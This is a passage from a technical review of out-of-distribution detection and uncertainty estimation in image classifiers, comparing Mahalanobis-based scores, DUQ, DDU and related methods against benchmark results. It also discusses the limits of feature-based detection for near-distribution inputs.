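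(C − 1) · K⁴ / C².

Kim and Yoon prove that an OOD input has a lower variance if its feature vector points in a sufficiently different direction from every class mean. In their idealized setting, the variance measures how much of the feature vector lies in the subspace spanned by the class means. When the variance is low, much of the vector lies in directions that do not separate the classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that images of house numbers stand out in these directions.

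The table compares AUROCs averaged over the OOD sets for each training set. The ImageNet figures are also averaged over a ResNet-50, a Swin transformer and a vision transformer.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.881 | 0.669 | 0.802 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.908 | 0.828 | 0.878 |
| MahaVar | 0.911 | 0.838 | 0.886 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.918 | 0.784 | 0.834 |

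Most of the improvement comes from scaling the features to unit length. The variance adds another 0.003 to 0.011, and alone it reaches only 0.599 on ImageNet. It helps more without this scaling, raising the ImageNet average from 0.802 to 0.868, which suggests that the two corrections partly address the same problem.

The gain also depends on the number of features. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and placing their means at equal distances from each other takes at least 999 dimensions. The variance raised the AUROC by 0.012 for both the ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, and the Swin transformer, which has 1,024. The gain was 0.003 for the vision transformer, which has only 768 features.

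Kim and Yoon chose α using OOD validation images. A poor choice can lower the AUROC by more than including the variance raises it. On the ResNet-50's validation data, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the AUROC from 0.928 to 0.893. They also tried a ratio of the two terms, which needs no α. For the ResNet-50, the ratio reached an AUROC of 0.884 on the test data, slightly above the tuned sum's 0.882.

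### How architecture and training change the ranking

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on networks trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and Tiny-ImageNet. The networks were a VGG-13 convolutional network, trained from scratch with three different losses, and a fine-tuned vision transformer. They used a separate model of images and text to sort the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups by similarity to the training images.

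For VGG-13, scores computed from the logits, such as the energy score, did best on the near group. As the images became more distant, more of the best scores used the position of the features relative to the class means or the boundaries between classes. For the vision transformer, no type of score dominated the near group, but the leading scores on more distant images included several that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.

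The training loss also mattered. With a loss that rewards the network for abstaining on difficult examples, the Mahalanobis distance was among the best scores for VGG-13 on the far group, where it was otherwise uncompetitive. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a study by Krumpl and others of 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet in different ways, in which none of 21 scores was best for every model.

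On the smaller datasets, Mahalanobis++ beat the original distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the vision transformer, but it was rarely among the best scores. On ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the original distance was best in 6%. The ImageNet results therefore may not carry over to small datasets.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to use eight measurements of a network's neural collapse to predict which scores would suit it, without any OOD data. They trained the predictor on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks, where it recommended about 8 of the 22 scores for each network. They judged each list by how far its best score fell short of the best of all 22. On the far group, this shortfall was 0.50 for the recommended lists and 2.57 for the best single fixed score.

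Random lists of the same length had a shortfall of 1.43, so much of that advantage comes from having eight chances instead of one. A developer would still need some way to choose from the list. The prediction also failed to transfer to more distant architectures in a test on 47 ImageNet models, where random lists did about as well as the predicted ones.

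## Separating missing knowledge from ambiguous labels

Standard image datasets contain few ambiguous images, so most of the experiments described so far compare unfamiliar images with clear, familiar ones. A deployed system also receives familiar inputs whose correct label is ambiguous. If it gives unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs the same low certainty score, a developer cannot tell whether collecting more data would help. DUQ has this problem, and DDU tries to solve it with two separate scores.

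### How DUQ mixes the two

Suppose a digit classifier's centroids for 3 and 8 are separated by a mean squared distance of 0.16. Both classes use the same matrix, so their distances are comparable. A scrawled digit halfway between the centroids is at a mean squared distance of 0.04 from each, because halving a distance divides its square by four. With a length scale of 0.1, its kernel value is 0.14 for both classes. A picture of a shoe might also be at a mean squared distance of 0.04 from the centroid for 3, but on the side facing away from 8. Its kernel value is 0.14 for 3 and almost 0 for 8. DUQ uses only the largest value, so both images get a certainty score of 0.14.

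Van Amersfoort and colleagues associate epistemic uncertainty with inputs far from all centroids. For aleatoric uncertainty, they expect the network to place two centroids close together and map an ambiguous input near both. They acknowledge having no formal way to distinguish the two in DUQ.

DUQ's loss encourages the network to move such centroids together. If half of the labels for an image are 3 and half are 8, the loss is lowest when both kernel values are 0.5. The average loss is then 1.39, compared with 2.15 when both are 0.14. For the halfway point to have a value of 0.5, the centroids would have to be 0.055 apart instead of 0.16. But a clear 3 on its own centroid would then have a kernel value of 0.06 for class 8, which would add a little to the loss. If ambiguous digits are rare, the many clear ones will tend to keep the centroids further apart.

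To test whether DUQ can learn ambiguity, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained it on two overlapping Gaussian classes in a plane. Its certainty was correctly lower where the classes overlap. However, the score still doesn't distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Even an ideally trained DUQ gives a score of 0.5 to an input that is equally likely to belong to either class, and it gives the same score to an unfamiliar input at a mean squared distance of 0.014 from one centroid.

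The other kernel values contain some of the missing information. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) describes a centroid method that uses the distance to the nearest centroid for epistemic uncertainty and the relative distances to all centroids for aleatoric uncertainty. In the example, the relative distances would correctly show that the scrawled digit is ambiguous and the shoe is not. But both images are equally far from the nearest centroid, so the digit would still look as unfamiliar as the shoe.

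### DDU's two-step rule

A density can avoid this problem, because it can be high between two class means if training examples lie there. DDU checks the density first and uses the softmax entropy only if the density is high:

1. If the density is low, the input is unfamiliar, and the system should trust neither the predicted class nor the entropy.
2. If the density and the entropy are both high, the input is familiar but ambiguous.
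3. If the density is high and the entropy is low, the input is familiar and clear.

Keeping the scores separate also lets a developer correct the softmax probabilities without affecting the density, which depends only on the features. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on validation data.

The table applies DDU's rule to four points in an example with two equally common Gaussian classes. Their means are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and each has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The class probabilities come from the two Gaussians, and a softmax layer can represent them exactly because the classes have the same covariance.

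| Features | Probability of the first class | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.9997 | 0.080 | Familiar and clear |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.022 | Familiar but ambiguous |
| (0, 5) | 0.9997 | 0.0000003 | Unfamiliar |
| (2, 5) | 0.5 | 0.00000008 | Unfamiliar |

The points (2, 0) and (2, 5) have the same softmax entropy, but the density is about 270,000 times higher at (2, 0). The softmax output is also the same at (0, 0) and (0, 5). The error is worse here because the system would be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data.

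However, ambiguity can also lower the density. At (2, 0) the density is 3.7 times lower than at a class mean, which is harmless here because roughly a quarter of ordinary examples have an even lower density. But if the class means were 8 units apart, the point halfway between them would be about 1,500 times less dense than a class mean, and DDU might treat an ambiguous input there as unfamiliar. This mistake is most likely when ambiguous inputs are rare in training, because many such inputs would stretch the fitted Gaussians towards each other and raise the density between them.

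### Why softmax entropy can misrank unfamiliar inputs

DDU's rule assumes that softmax entropy is a poor guide to unfamiliarity. Mukhoti and colleagues support this with an argument about ensembles. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction has two parts:

total entropy = disagreement between members + average entropy of the members

Suppose an ensemble has the same total entropy for an unfamiliar input and an ambiguous one, but its members disagree more about the unfamiliar one. The members' average entropy must then be lower for the unfamiliar input, so at least one member has lower entropy for it than for the ambiguous one. A developer who had trained only that network would rank the unfamiliar input as less uncertain.

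For example, two networks in an ensemble might classify a shoe as a 3 or an 8 with probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). Both might give (0.5, 0.5) for a scrawled digit. The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) for both images, with an entropy of 0.69. But the entropy of each network's prediction is 0.06 for the shoe and 0.69 for the digit. The disagreement between the networks shows that the shoe is unfamiliar, which a single network's prediction cannot show.

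The general result, Proposition 5.2 in the DDU paper, allows the total entropies to differ by up to ε. If disagreement is higher for the unfamiliar input by more than δ, some members have an entropy for it that is lower by more than δ − ε. The proposition has three limits:

- It guarantees a wrong ranking only if δ is at least as large as ε.
- It does not show how many members rank the pair wrongly.
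- It takes disagreement within an ensemble as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The condition on total entropy also usually fails when the familiar input is clear, because that input's total entropy is close to zero. The proposition therefore explains why softmax entropy confuses unfamiliar inputs with ambiguous ones, but not why it would confuse them with clear ones. This is consistent with softmax entropy's fairly good results on CIFAR-10, where most images are clear.

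Mukhoti and colleagues also observed the effect directly in five networks they trained on one-dimensional data with mixed labels near −4 and 4. They treated the region between −2 and 2 as OOD. All five networks had high entropy where the labels were mixed, but in the OOD region their entropies ranged from low to high and they disagreed about the class. The distribution of softmax entropies on images of SVHN house numbers also varied considerably among 30 Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

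### Why one mixture model cannot do both jobs

The class Gaussians also give class probabilities, so DDU could in principle do without the softmax layer. Proposition 5.3 is the argument against this. A mixture model's log-likelihood for a feature vector z with label y is a sum of two terms:

log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z)

Training a softmax layer maximizes the log-probability of the labels given the features. Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA) maximizes the sum of that term and the log-density of the features, so it may give up some accuracy in the class probabilities for a better density. If the classes form well-separated clusters, the same mixture with one Gaussian per class can be best for both classification and density estimation. Ambiguous or noisy labels make the clusters overlap, and then the best mixture for classification generally differs from the best one for density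 estimation.

The proposition shows that a conflict can exist, but not how large it is. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrated the conflict with three Gaussian classes in a plane and 4% label noise. They fitted a mixture in three ways and measured each fit's average loss on each task.

| What the fit optimizes | Loss on labels | Loss on density |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.179 | 5.30 |
| Both together (GDA) | 0.217 | 4.76 |
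| Density | | 4.71 |

GDA came close to the best density, but its loss on the labels was about a fifth higher than the best. Its predictions also had almost no entropy at a point that should have been ambiguous. A mixture can give mixed probabilities over a wide area only if its Gaussians overlap widely, which spreads density over regions with few examples.

The conflict was smaller on CIFAR-10. Classifying images with the Gaussians instead of the softmax layer lowered a Wide-ResNet's accuracy only from 96.0% to 95.9%, but raised its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 2.3% to 4.1%. Both calibration errors were measured without temperature scaling, which lowered the softmax layer's error to 0.85%. Temperature scaling might easily correct part of the Gaussians' disadvantage too, but Mukhoti and colleagues don't report that result.

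### Ambiguous digits and clothing

To test DDU on ambiguous data, Mukhoti and colleagues created Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary MNIST digits with an equal number of ambiguous ones. They made the ambiguous images with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs images from those codes. Decoding a mixture of the codes for two digits gives an image that resembles both. They drew several labels for each image from the probabilities predicted by an ensemble of digit classifiers.

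They trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and used Fashion-MNIST clothing as OOD inputs. The table gives AUROCs.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization (DDU) | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy performed about equally in all three networks, because many pictures of clothing had the same entropy as ambiguous digits. Feature density separated clothing from digits almost perfectly in the DDU network, but did worse than softmax entropy in LeNet. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the LeNet result to feature collapse. The DDU network differs from the others in architecture and normalization, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

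The test also favours DDU in two ways. Half of the training images were ambiguous, so the density was fitted to many examples from the regions between classes. Mukhoti and colleagues had also removed generated images on which an ensemble's members disagreed strongly, to get rid of unrecognisable ones. The remaining ambiguous images therefore had little epistemic uncertainty by the ensemble's measure, whereas a real ambiguous input, such as a badly photographed image of a rare skin lesion, may have both kinds of uncertainty.

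Another experiment tested whether more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. The researchers trained networks on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST. The average softmax entropy of test images changed little, at 0.74, 0.66 and 0.83. The average log density rose from −270 trillion to −79 trillion, then to −1,279.

The jump is in the expected direction, but its size probably has more to do with the covariance matrices than with how much the network has learned. With 1% or 2% of the data, each class has about 120 or 240 images, fewer than the 512 features of a ResNet-18, so its covariance matrix is singular. With 10%, each class has about 1,200 images and the matrix can be inverted.

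On CIFAR-10, the log density rose more gradually, from −1,715 with a tenth of the data to −325 with all of it, while disagreement in an ensemble fell from 0.46 to 0.05. This is better evidence, but the densities are not in the same units because each network has its own feature space.

### Choosing examples to label

Active learning tests in practice whether a method separates missing knowledge from ambiguous labels. Labelling an ambiguous image teaches a model little, so a model that selects images by epistemic uncertainty should learn more from the same number of labels.

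Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and repeatedly added the five ranked most uncertain by the score being tested. Reaching 90% accuracy took 245 labels with softmax entropy, 160 with DDU's density, 155 with the disagreement among an ensemble of three networks, and 185 with the entropy of that ensemble's averaged prediction. DDU thus nearly matched the better ensemble score while training one network per round instead of three. On CIFAR-10, DDU also did better than softmax entropy and was competitive with the ensemble.

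The difference was larger when the pool of images to choose from included 60,000 ambiguous digits and only 1,000 clear ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while the softmax network never got much above 50%. DUQ, SNGP and the density of a VGG-16 also did much worse than DDU. Selecting by an ensemble's disagreement worked well, but selecting by the entropy of its averaged prediction worked less well. One would expect this result if DUQ and softmax entropy keep choosing ambiguous images. However, a pool in which 98% of the images are ambiguous is an extreme case, and Mukhoti and colleagues do not list random selection among their baselines.

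The *probly* benchmark of November 2026 did include it, and DDU's density performed much worse there. The scores below are accuracies averaged over all rounds. The two right-hand columns are for an ordinary network that selects examples either at random or by margin, which means picking those whose two most probable classes are closest in probability.

| Task | DDU, density | DDU, total uncertainty | Random | Margin |
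|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with 5 classes | 0.693 | 0.839 | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Table of 26 letters | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.794 | 0.815 |

DDU doesn't define a measure of total uncertainty, so for CIFAR-10 the benchmark used DDU's softmax entropy. DDU did better with this measure than with the density in all three tasks. In the five-class table, the density did much worse than random selection. Some of that 0.182 gap could come from DDU's changes to the network, but switching from density to total uncertainty recovered 0.146 of it.

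Selecting by density may work badly on the five-class table because the pool is so large. The pool starts with about 800,000 rows, and each round adds only the 100 most extreme outliers, roughly one row in 8,000. Labels for such rows may carry little information about the rest of the data. On the letters table, the first round takes 1,000 of about 15,000 rows, so the selected rows are less extreme, and density did better than random selection. A poorly estimated covariance is a less likely explanation. The network has 1,024 features, and neither table ever has that many examples per class, yet density failed on only one of them.

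Other epistemic scores also failed on the same table, so the problem isn't specific to feature density. A deep ensemble scored 0.783 when it selected rows by disagreement and 0.857 when it selected them by total uncertainty. Dropout, which repeats predictions with random parts of the network switched off, scored 0.655 and 0.822 respectively. The *probly* researchers suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are useful. With few labels, a network hasn't learned exactly where those boundaries are, so high softmax entropy there can partly reflect missing knowledge.

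The two sets of results are compatible if the value of separating the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the pool. Softmax entropy wastes labels on images that no amount of data can resolve when most of the pool is ambiguous, but it also carries information about the class boundaries that is useful when little of the pool is ambiguous. A developer seldom knows in advance which kind of pool they have, so it would help to compare both scores with random selection on a small sample first. The results for clean digits are harder to reconcile, since density clearly beat softmax entropy on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 in the newer benchmark.

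### Benchmarks of the separation

Two scores separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty only if each responds to its own kind and not to the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether 19 methods achieve this. They measured epistemic performance by how well a score detected photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. For aleatoric performance, they compared scores with how much people disagreed when labelling the same images.

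The methods that split an ensemble's entropy into two parts, as in the formula above, failed this test. On ImageNet, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that produce them, including deep ensembles. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. In practice, the disagreement used in Proposition 5.2 to measure epistemic uncertainty often rises and falls with aleatoric uncertainty.

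DDU does not use this formula, so the correlation test did not cover its two scores. But DDU was the worst method at detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs, with an AUROC of 0.675. This is close to the 0.681 it scored on near-OOD images in the *probly* benchmark, which also used a pretrained ResNet-50. DUQ had memory and stability problems on ImageNet, so Mucsányi and colleagues could test it only on CIFAR-10.

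The Mahalanobis score detected corrupted photographs best and had no correlation with disagreement among the human labellers, while nearly all other methods had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with that disagreement. When Mucsányi and colleagues paired the Mahalanobis score with the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax network, the two had a rank correlation of only 0.15. Like DDU, this pair uses one score from the features and another from the softmax output, so the general design can work even though DDU's own density did poorly.

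An important weakness of the Mahalanobis result is that the method tuned its detector on photographs with the same corruptions, at the same strength, as the test photographs. Its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one level stronger. A low correlation with ambiguity also doesn't by itself make a score useful, because random numbers would have one too.

Using corrupted photographs complicates the results for every method, because blurring a photograph makes it unlike the training data but can also make the object harder for a person to identify. A score that responds only to unfamiliarity might do worse on this test than one that also responds to ambiguity. An experiment with sharp photographs of objects absent from the training data would separate the two effects better.

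Later papers draw different lessons from the benchmark. *Finer Disentanglement of Aleatoric Uncertainty Can Accelerate Chemical Histopathology Imaging* (2025) concludes that methods based on feature space are the most competitive at isolating epistemic uncertainty. That fits the Mahalanobis score but not DDU. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that single-pass methods such as DUQ and DDU cannot represent several competing explanations of the data, a limit that better features would not remove. If an ensemble's members are divided between "3" and "8", a developer can see which predictions the missing data leave open, whereas a low density shows only that the input is unusual.

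*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, questions whether the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are needed. It notes that in the benchmark, aleatoric scores detected OOD inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and epistemic scores predicted disagreement among labellers about as well as aleatoric ones. It recommends starting from the task instead. For a system that may decline to answer, the paper describes combinations like DDU's as withholding a prediction if either density is low or entropy is high. Such a system can be useful even if its two scores overlap, as long as each catches some errors that the other misses. Overlap is a bigger problem in active learning, because the system has to know which uncertain inputs are worth labelling.

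## Unfamiliar inputs whose features look familiar

A network can learn to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. If it gives dogs the same features as cats, fitting the feature density better cannot help detect the dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that this weakness affects every score computed from a classifier trained only on known classes. Such scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, but an input can come from a completely different distribution and still have ordinary features.

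### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. With dogs as OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Softmax confidence can fail in the same way. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

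An earlier study of how features move during training suggests a mechanism. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that a network with random starting weights maps nearly all inputs close to a single point in feature space. Training then moves the features F(x) of every input x, including inputs outside the training set:

dF(x)/dt = −Σₘ Θ(x, xₘ) · gₘ

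The sum runs over training examples xₘ, and gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of xₘ. Θ(x, xₘ) is large when weight changes that move the features of xₘ also move those of x, so it acts as a measure of similarity between the two inputs.

During training, the features of inputs that resemble no training example hardly move. Huang and colleagues therefore treated features close to the starting point as a sign of unfamiliarity, and located that point by feeding random noise to the trained network. But a dog has fur, ears and eyes much like a cat's, so training on cats probably moves the dog's features away from the starting point too. Huang and colleagues did not test this case.

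Li and colleagues conclude that the features of dogs and cats almost entirely overlap. They base this on a plot of the first two principal components, but the features could still differ in other directions. The low AUROC alone doesn't show whether the features lack the information needed to tell dogs from cats or the score fails to use it.

### Missing information and unused information

To separate these two causes, Li and colleagues studied a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), all trained on ImageNet. Their OOD sets were Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

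One experiment compared the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with two methods with access to out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The first applies principal component analysis to the familiar and OOD features together and keeps the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gives the highest AUROC. The second is an oracle, a linear classifier trained on features labelled as familiar or OOD and tested on held-out features.

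Suppose the AUROC is 0.75 for the ordinary distance, 0.87 for the distance in the best components and 0.92 for the oracle. The oracle is 0.08 short of a perfect score, which counts as error from indistinguishable features because even a classifier that has seen OOD examples makes it. The gain of 0.12 from choosing components counts as error from irrelevant features. The remaining 0.05, between the best components and the oracle, has other causes.

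In the real experiments, keeping only the best components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. But on the harder OOD sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate familiar from OOD features.

A feature-based method can outperform the oracle, although Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible for any such method. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only divide feature space with a plane. If familiar features cluster around 0 and OOD features lie at −5 and 5, it does no better than chance, while the distance from 0 separates them perfectly. The oracle is a useful estimate of the best possible score, but the features may still contain some information that it misses.

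### Why familiar data do not reveal the useful directions

A developer needs OOD images to obtain the 10-point gain, because they help to find the useful components and to choose how many to keep. For example, suppose familiar and OOD features each have a variance of 0.5 along some direction, and their means are 4 apart. An equal mixture of the two has a variance of 4.5 along that direction, so principal component analysis of the mixture would rank the direction much higher than an analysis of familiar features alone would.

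The best components also depend on the OOD set. For ViT-S/16, using the top 32 components for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to cancel irrelevant directions using familiar data alone, gave little or no improvement for the vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, gives a mathematical reason. If familiar and OOD features are Gaussian with the same covariance, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on the distance between their means, measured in units of spread, but not on the direction of the shift. A detector fitted only to familiar data cannot give extra weight to that direction.

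The loss in detection performance can be large. Suppose there are 512 independent features, and OOD inputs differ from familiar ones by three standard deviations along one direction. A linear classifier that uses only this direction has an AUROC of 0.98. The Mahalanobis distance reaches only about 0.58, because noise from the other features hides most of the shift. Computing the distance from only 32 directions would raise the AUROC to about 0.76 if they include the shifted one, but lower it to 0.5 if they don't.

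A more accurate density would not help in this example, because the Gaussian is already exact. An exact density can even do worse than an inaccurate one. Li and colleagues give an example with a single feature whose familiar values average 0 and whose OOD values average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of familiar values gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger values as less familiar gives 0.92, although no density centred on the familiar data would rank inputs this way. If the OOD values averaged −2 instead, the same ranking would give 0.08.

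They found a similar conflict in real features. As they moved the covariance for a ResNet-50 from its estimated value towards the identity matrix, the Gaussians fitted familiar ImageNet features less well, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

Balachandran measured the gap between supervised and unsupervised detection on four networks and several standard OOD sets. The gap was largest for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. A linear classifier trained on both datasets reached 0.953, while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores reached 0.635. For clearly different images, such as house numbers and textures, the unsupervised scores ranged from 0.75 to 1.00. Li and colleagues' argument therefore matters most for near-OOD inputs.

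A mistake in the test can produce the same result. Balachandran first noticed the gap in a document classifier that had to flag memos as OOD, where the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.555. But the network had trained on memos, and the density fit included them, so it was correct for the detector to classify them as familiar. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the score rose to 0.937.

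In 20 control tests, he fitted the density without a class that the network had learned to recognise. The better of the two unsupervised scores had an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00 in these tests. A density can therefore flag a class left out of its fit if the network has learned to separate that class from the others. A network trained on both cats and dogs would probably pass the dog test even if the density were fitted without dogs.

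### Would a distance-preserving network notice the dog?

The distance constraints in DUQ and DDU address this argument most directly, although Li and colleagues do not discuss them. A feature extractor that met the lower bound on distances could not give a dog exactly the same features as a cat.

But the dog's features could still lie among the cats' features. Photographs of cats differ in pose, background and lighting, so two of them may be further apart in pixels than photographs of a cat and a dog on the same sofa. Suppose cat photographs are typically 20 apart and the dog's is 15 from the nearest cat's. If the network multiplies every distance by a factor between 0.5 and 1, the dog's features are at least 7.5 from that cat's. Two cats' features are typically 10 to 20 apart, so the dog may not stand out.

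Pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning because it counts all changes equally. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which can be scaled from 0 to 1. Brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image by 5.5. Changing every value in a 6 × 6 patch around the animal's muzzle by 0.3 moves it by only 3.1, but could do far more to make a cat look like a dog.

A tighter constraint would not solve the problem. A feature extractor that preserved pixel distances exactly could only rotate, reflect and shift the space of images. The Mahalanobis distance computed from its features would then equal the one computed from the raw pixels, so the network would contribute nothing to the score.

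The dog test requires a distance that is small between any two cats and large between a cat and a dog. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest building known invariances into the network, as convolutions do for shifts of the image. This removes some irrelevant differences, but someone has to know which ones they are. The labels of a classifier for cats, aeroplanes and trucks don't help, because they depend on neither the difference between cats and dogs nor the colour of the sofa in a photo.

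The available experiments give little reason to expect that a distance constraint would help detect the dog as unfamiliar. Spectral normalization barely improved how well the density score separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, and DDU did worse than a plain network on *probly*'s near-OOD ImageNet test. A direct test would be to train DDU on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with and without spectral normalization, and use dogs as the OOD inputs.

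### Training for more than the class labels

Changing the training objective might make the network keep information that the labels do not require. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, analyse why ordinary training discards it. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help to choose between diagnoses. They divide an input x into features x_y that determine the class and independent features x_d that show what kind of image it is. They then consider a representation z that minimizes

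I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

while keeping everything needed to predict the label y. Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how much prediction counts relative to compression. They prove that the best z satisfies I(x_d; z) = 0, so it contains no information about the kind of image.

Real networks do not compress their inputs this completely, so the theorem describes a tendency at most. Yang and colleagues tested it on 11 datasets that each contain one kind of image, such as satellite photographs, tissue samples or playing cards. They held out a third of the classes as OOD inputs and also tested on entirely different images, such as digits and house numbers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the datasets, excluding a dataset of rock images that gave unusual results. DINOv2 is a vision model trained without labels on a large, varied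 collection of images.

| Network | Score | New classes | Other kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | Mahalanobis | 0.784 | 0.944 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | Mahalanobis | 0.789 | 0.876 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 0.759 | 0.934 |
| DINOv2, frozen | Nearest neighbours | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| Frozen DINOv2 filter, then ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours | 0.758 | 0.992 |

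Contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images apart, hardly changed the result for new classes. The contrastively trained network did worse on other kinds of image, but the loss may not be the cause, because that network started from random weights while the ordinary ResNet-50 started from pretrained ones.

Frozen DINOv2 features recognised other kinds of image almost perfectly but were the worst at detecting new classes. The method in the last row therefore uses them only as a filter. It rejects an image if it is farther from its 50th nearest neighbour than 99% of the training images are from theirs, and scores the rest using the ResNet-50's features. The filter catches a house number sent to a tissue classifier, but it does not help with a dog sent to a cat classifier, because the dog passes through it.

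A further step is to train the network on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which Li and colleagues tried in two ways. One, outlier exposure, trains the network to give every class the same probability on a collection of outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and Tiny-ImageNet photographs as the outliers, this improved detection on most OOD sets, but not on MNIST digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images that a useful classifier should handle, namely corrupted CIFAR-10 images and images of the same classes from other datasets.

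The other version gives the classifier an additional class for unfamiliar inputs. Li's group trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the additional class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to this class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Adding dogs to the outliers would probably prevent the failure in the dog test, but another unfamiliar animal could cause the same failure.

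### Adding the logits

If a network gives an image of a dog exactly the same features as an image of a cat, it also gives them the same logits, because it computes the logits from the features. Some methods combine a feature score with a logit score to detect inputs that one score alone would miss, but this can help only when the features differ and one of the scores doesn't reflect the difference. The same limit applies to DDU, which uses feature density and softmax entropy.

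Li and colleagues tested the sum of the normalized Mahalanobis score and softmax confidence. They also tested ViM, an established method that combines features and logits. The sum beat both its parts on Textures for some models. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, the sum had no clear advantage, and ViM did not consistently beat the simpler scores.

The logit part can also add errors. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes a classifier uncertain even though the images are familiar. When Li's group compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, logit scores had AUROCs of about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about the unfamiliar striped images in Textures as about familiar images.

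### Larger models and more data

A model trained on more varied images should be more likely to learn what separates a cat from a dog. Li and colleagues found that scale does help, but slowly. Even with features from the largest of the 12 models in their scaling test, a ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. For every model, the best of six practical scores performed worse than the oracle, and using OOD data to choose components closed much of the gap.

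More data can also make the test easier if it includes the supposedly unfamiliar classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which many vision models are pretrained before they are fine-tuned on ImageNet. In a comparison of 54 models, those pretrained on ImageNet-21k detected ImageNet-OOD much better than others of similar accuracy. This fits Balachandran's control experiments, in which networks had learned the classes that were left out when the density was fitted. The better detection helps a developer whose unfamiliar inputs appear in the pretraining data, but it does not show that the model would detect classes absent from all its training data.

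In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a newer, much harder benchmark from 655 ImageNet validation images that carry the label of a known class but show something else. One shows a fish called a Denison barb but is labelled as an electric ray. They tested eight classifiers with 21 scores, including Mahalanobis scores, nearest neighbours and two feature–logit combinations, and set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images.

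With the best score for each model, a ResNet-50 wrongly accepted 80.2% of the OOD images. DINOv3-7B, which has about 260 times as many parameters, accepted 64.4%. EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier, accepted 65.0% of them and 16.9% of the images in NINCO. These figures are slightly optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues used the test images to choose each model's best score.

The benchmark may also be unusually hard for classifiers. ImageNet's training images were labelled in a similar way, so they probably contain similar mistakes. If some training images labelled "electric ray" actually show barbs, then the network has trained on barbs and their features are familiar.

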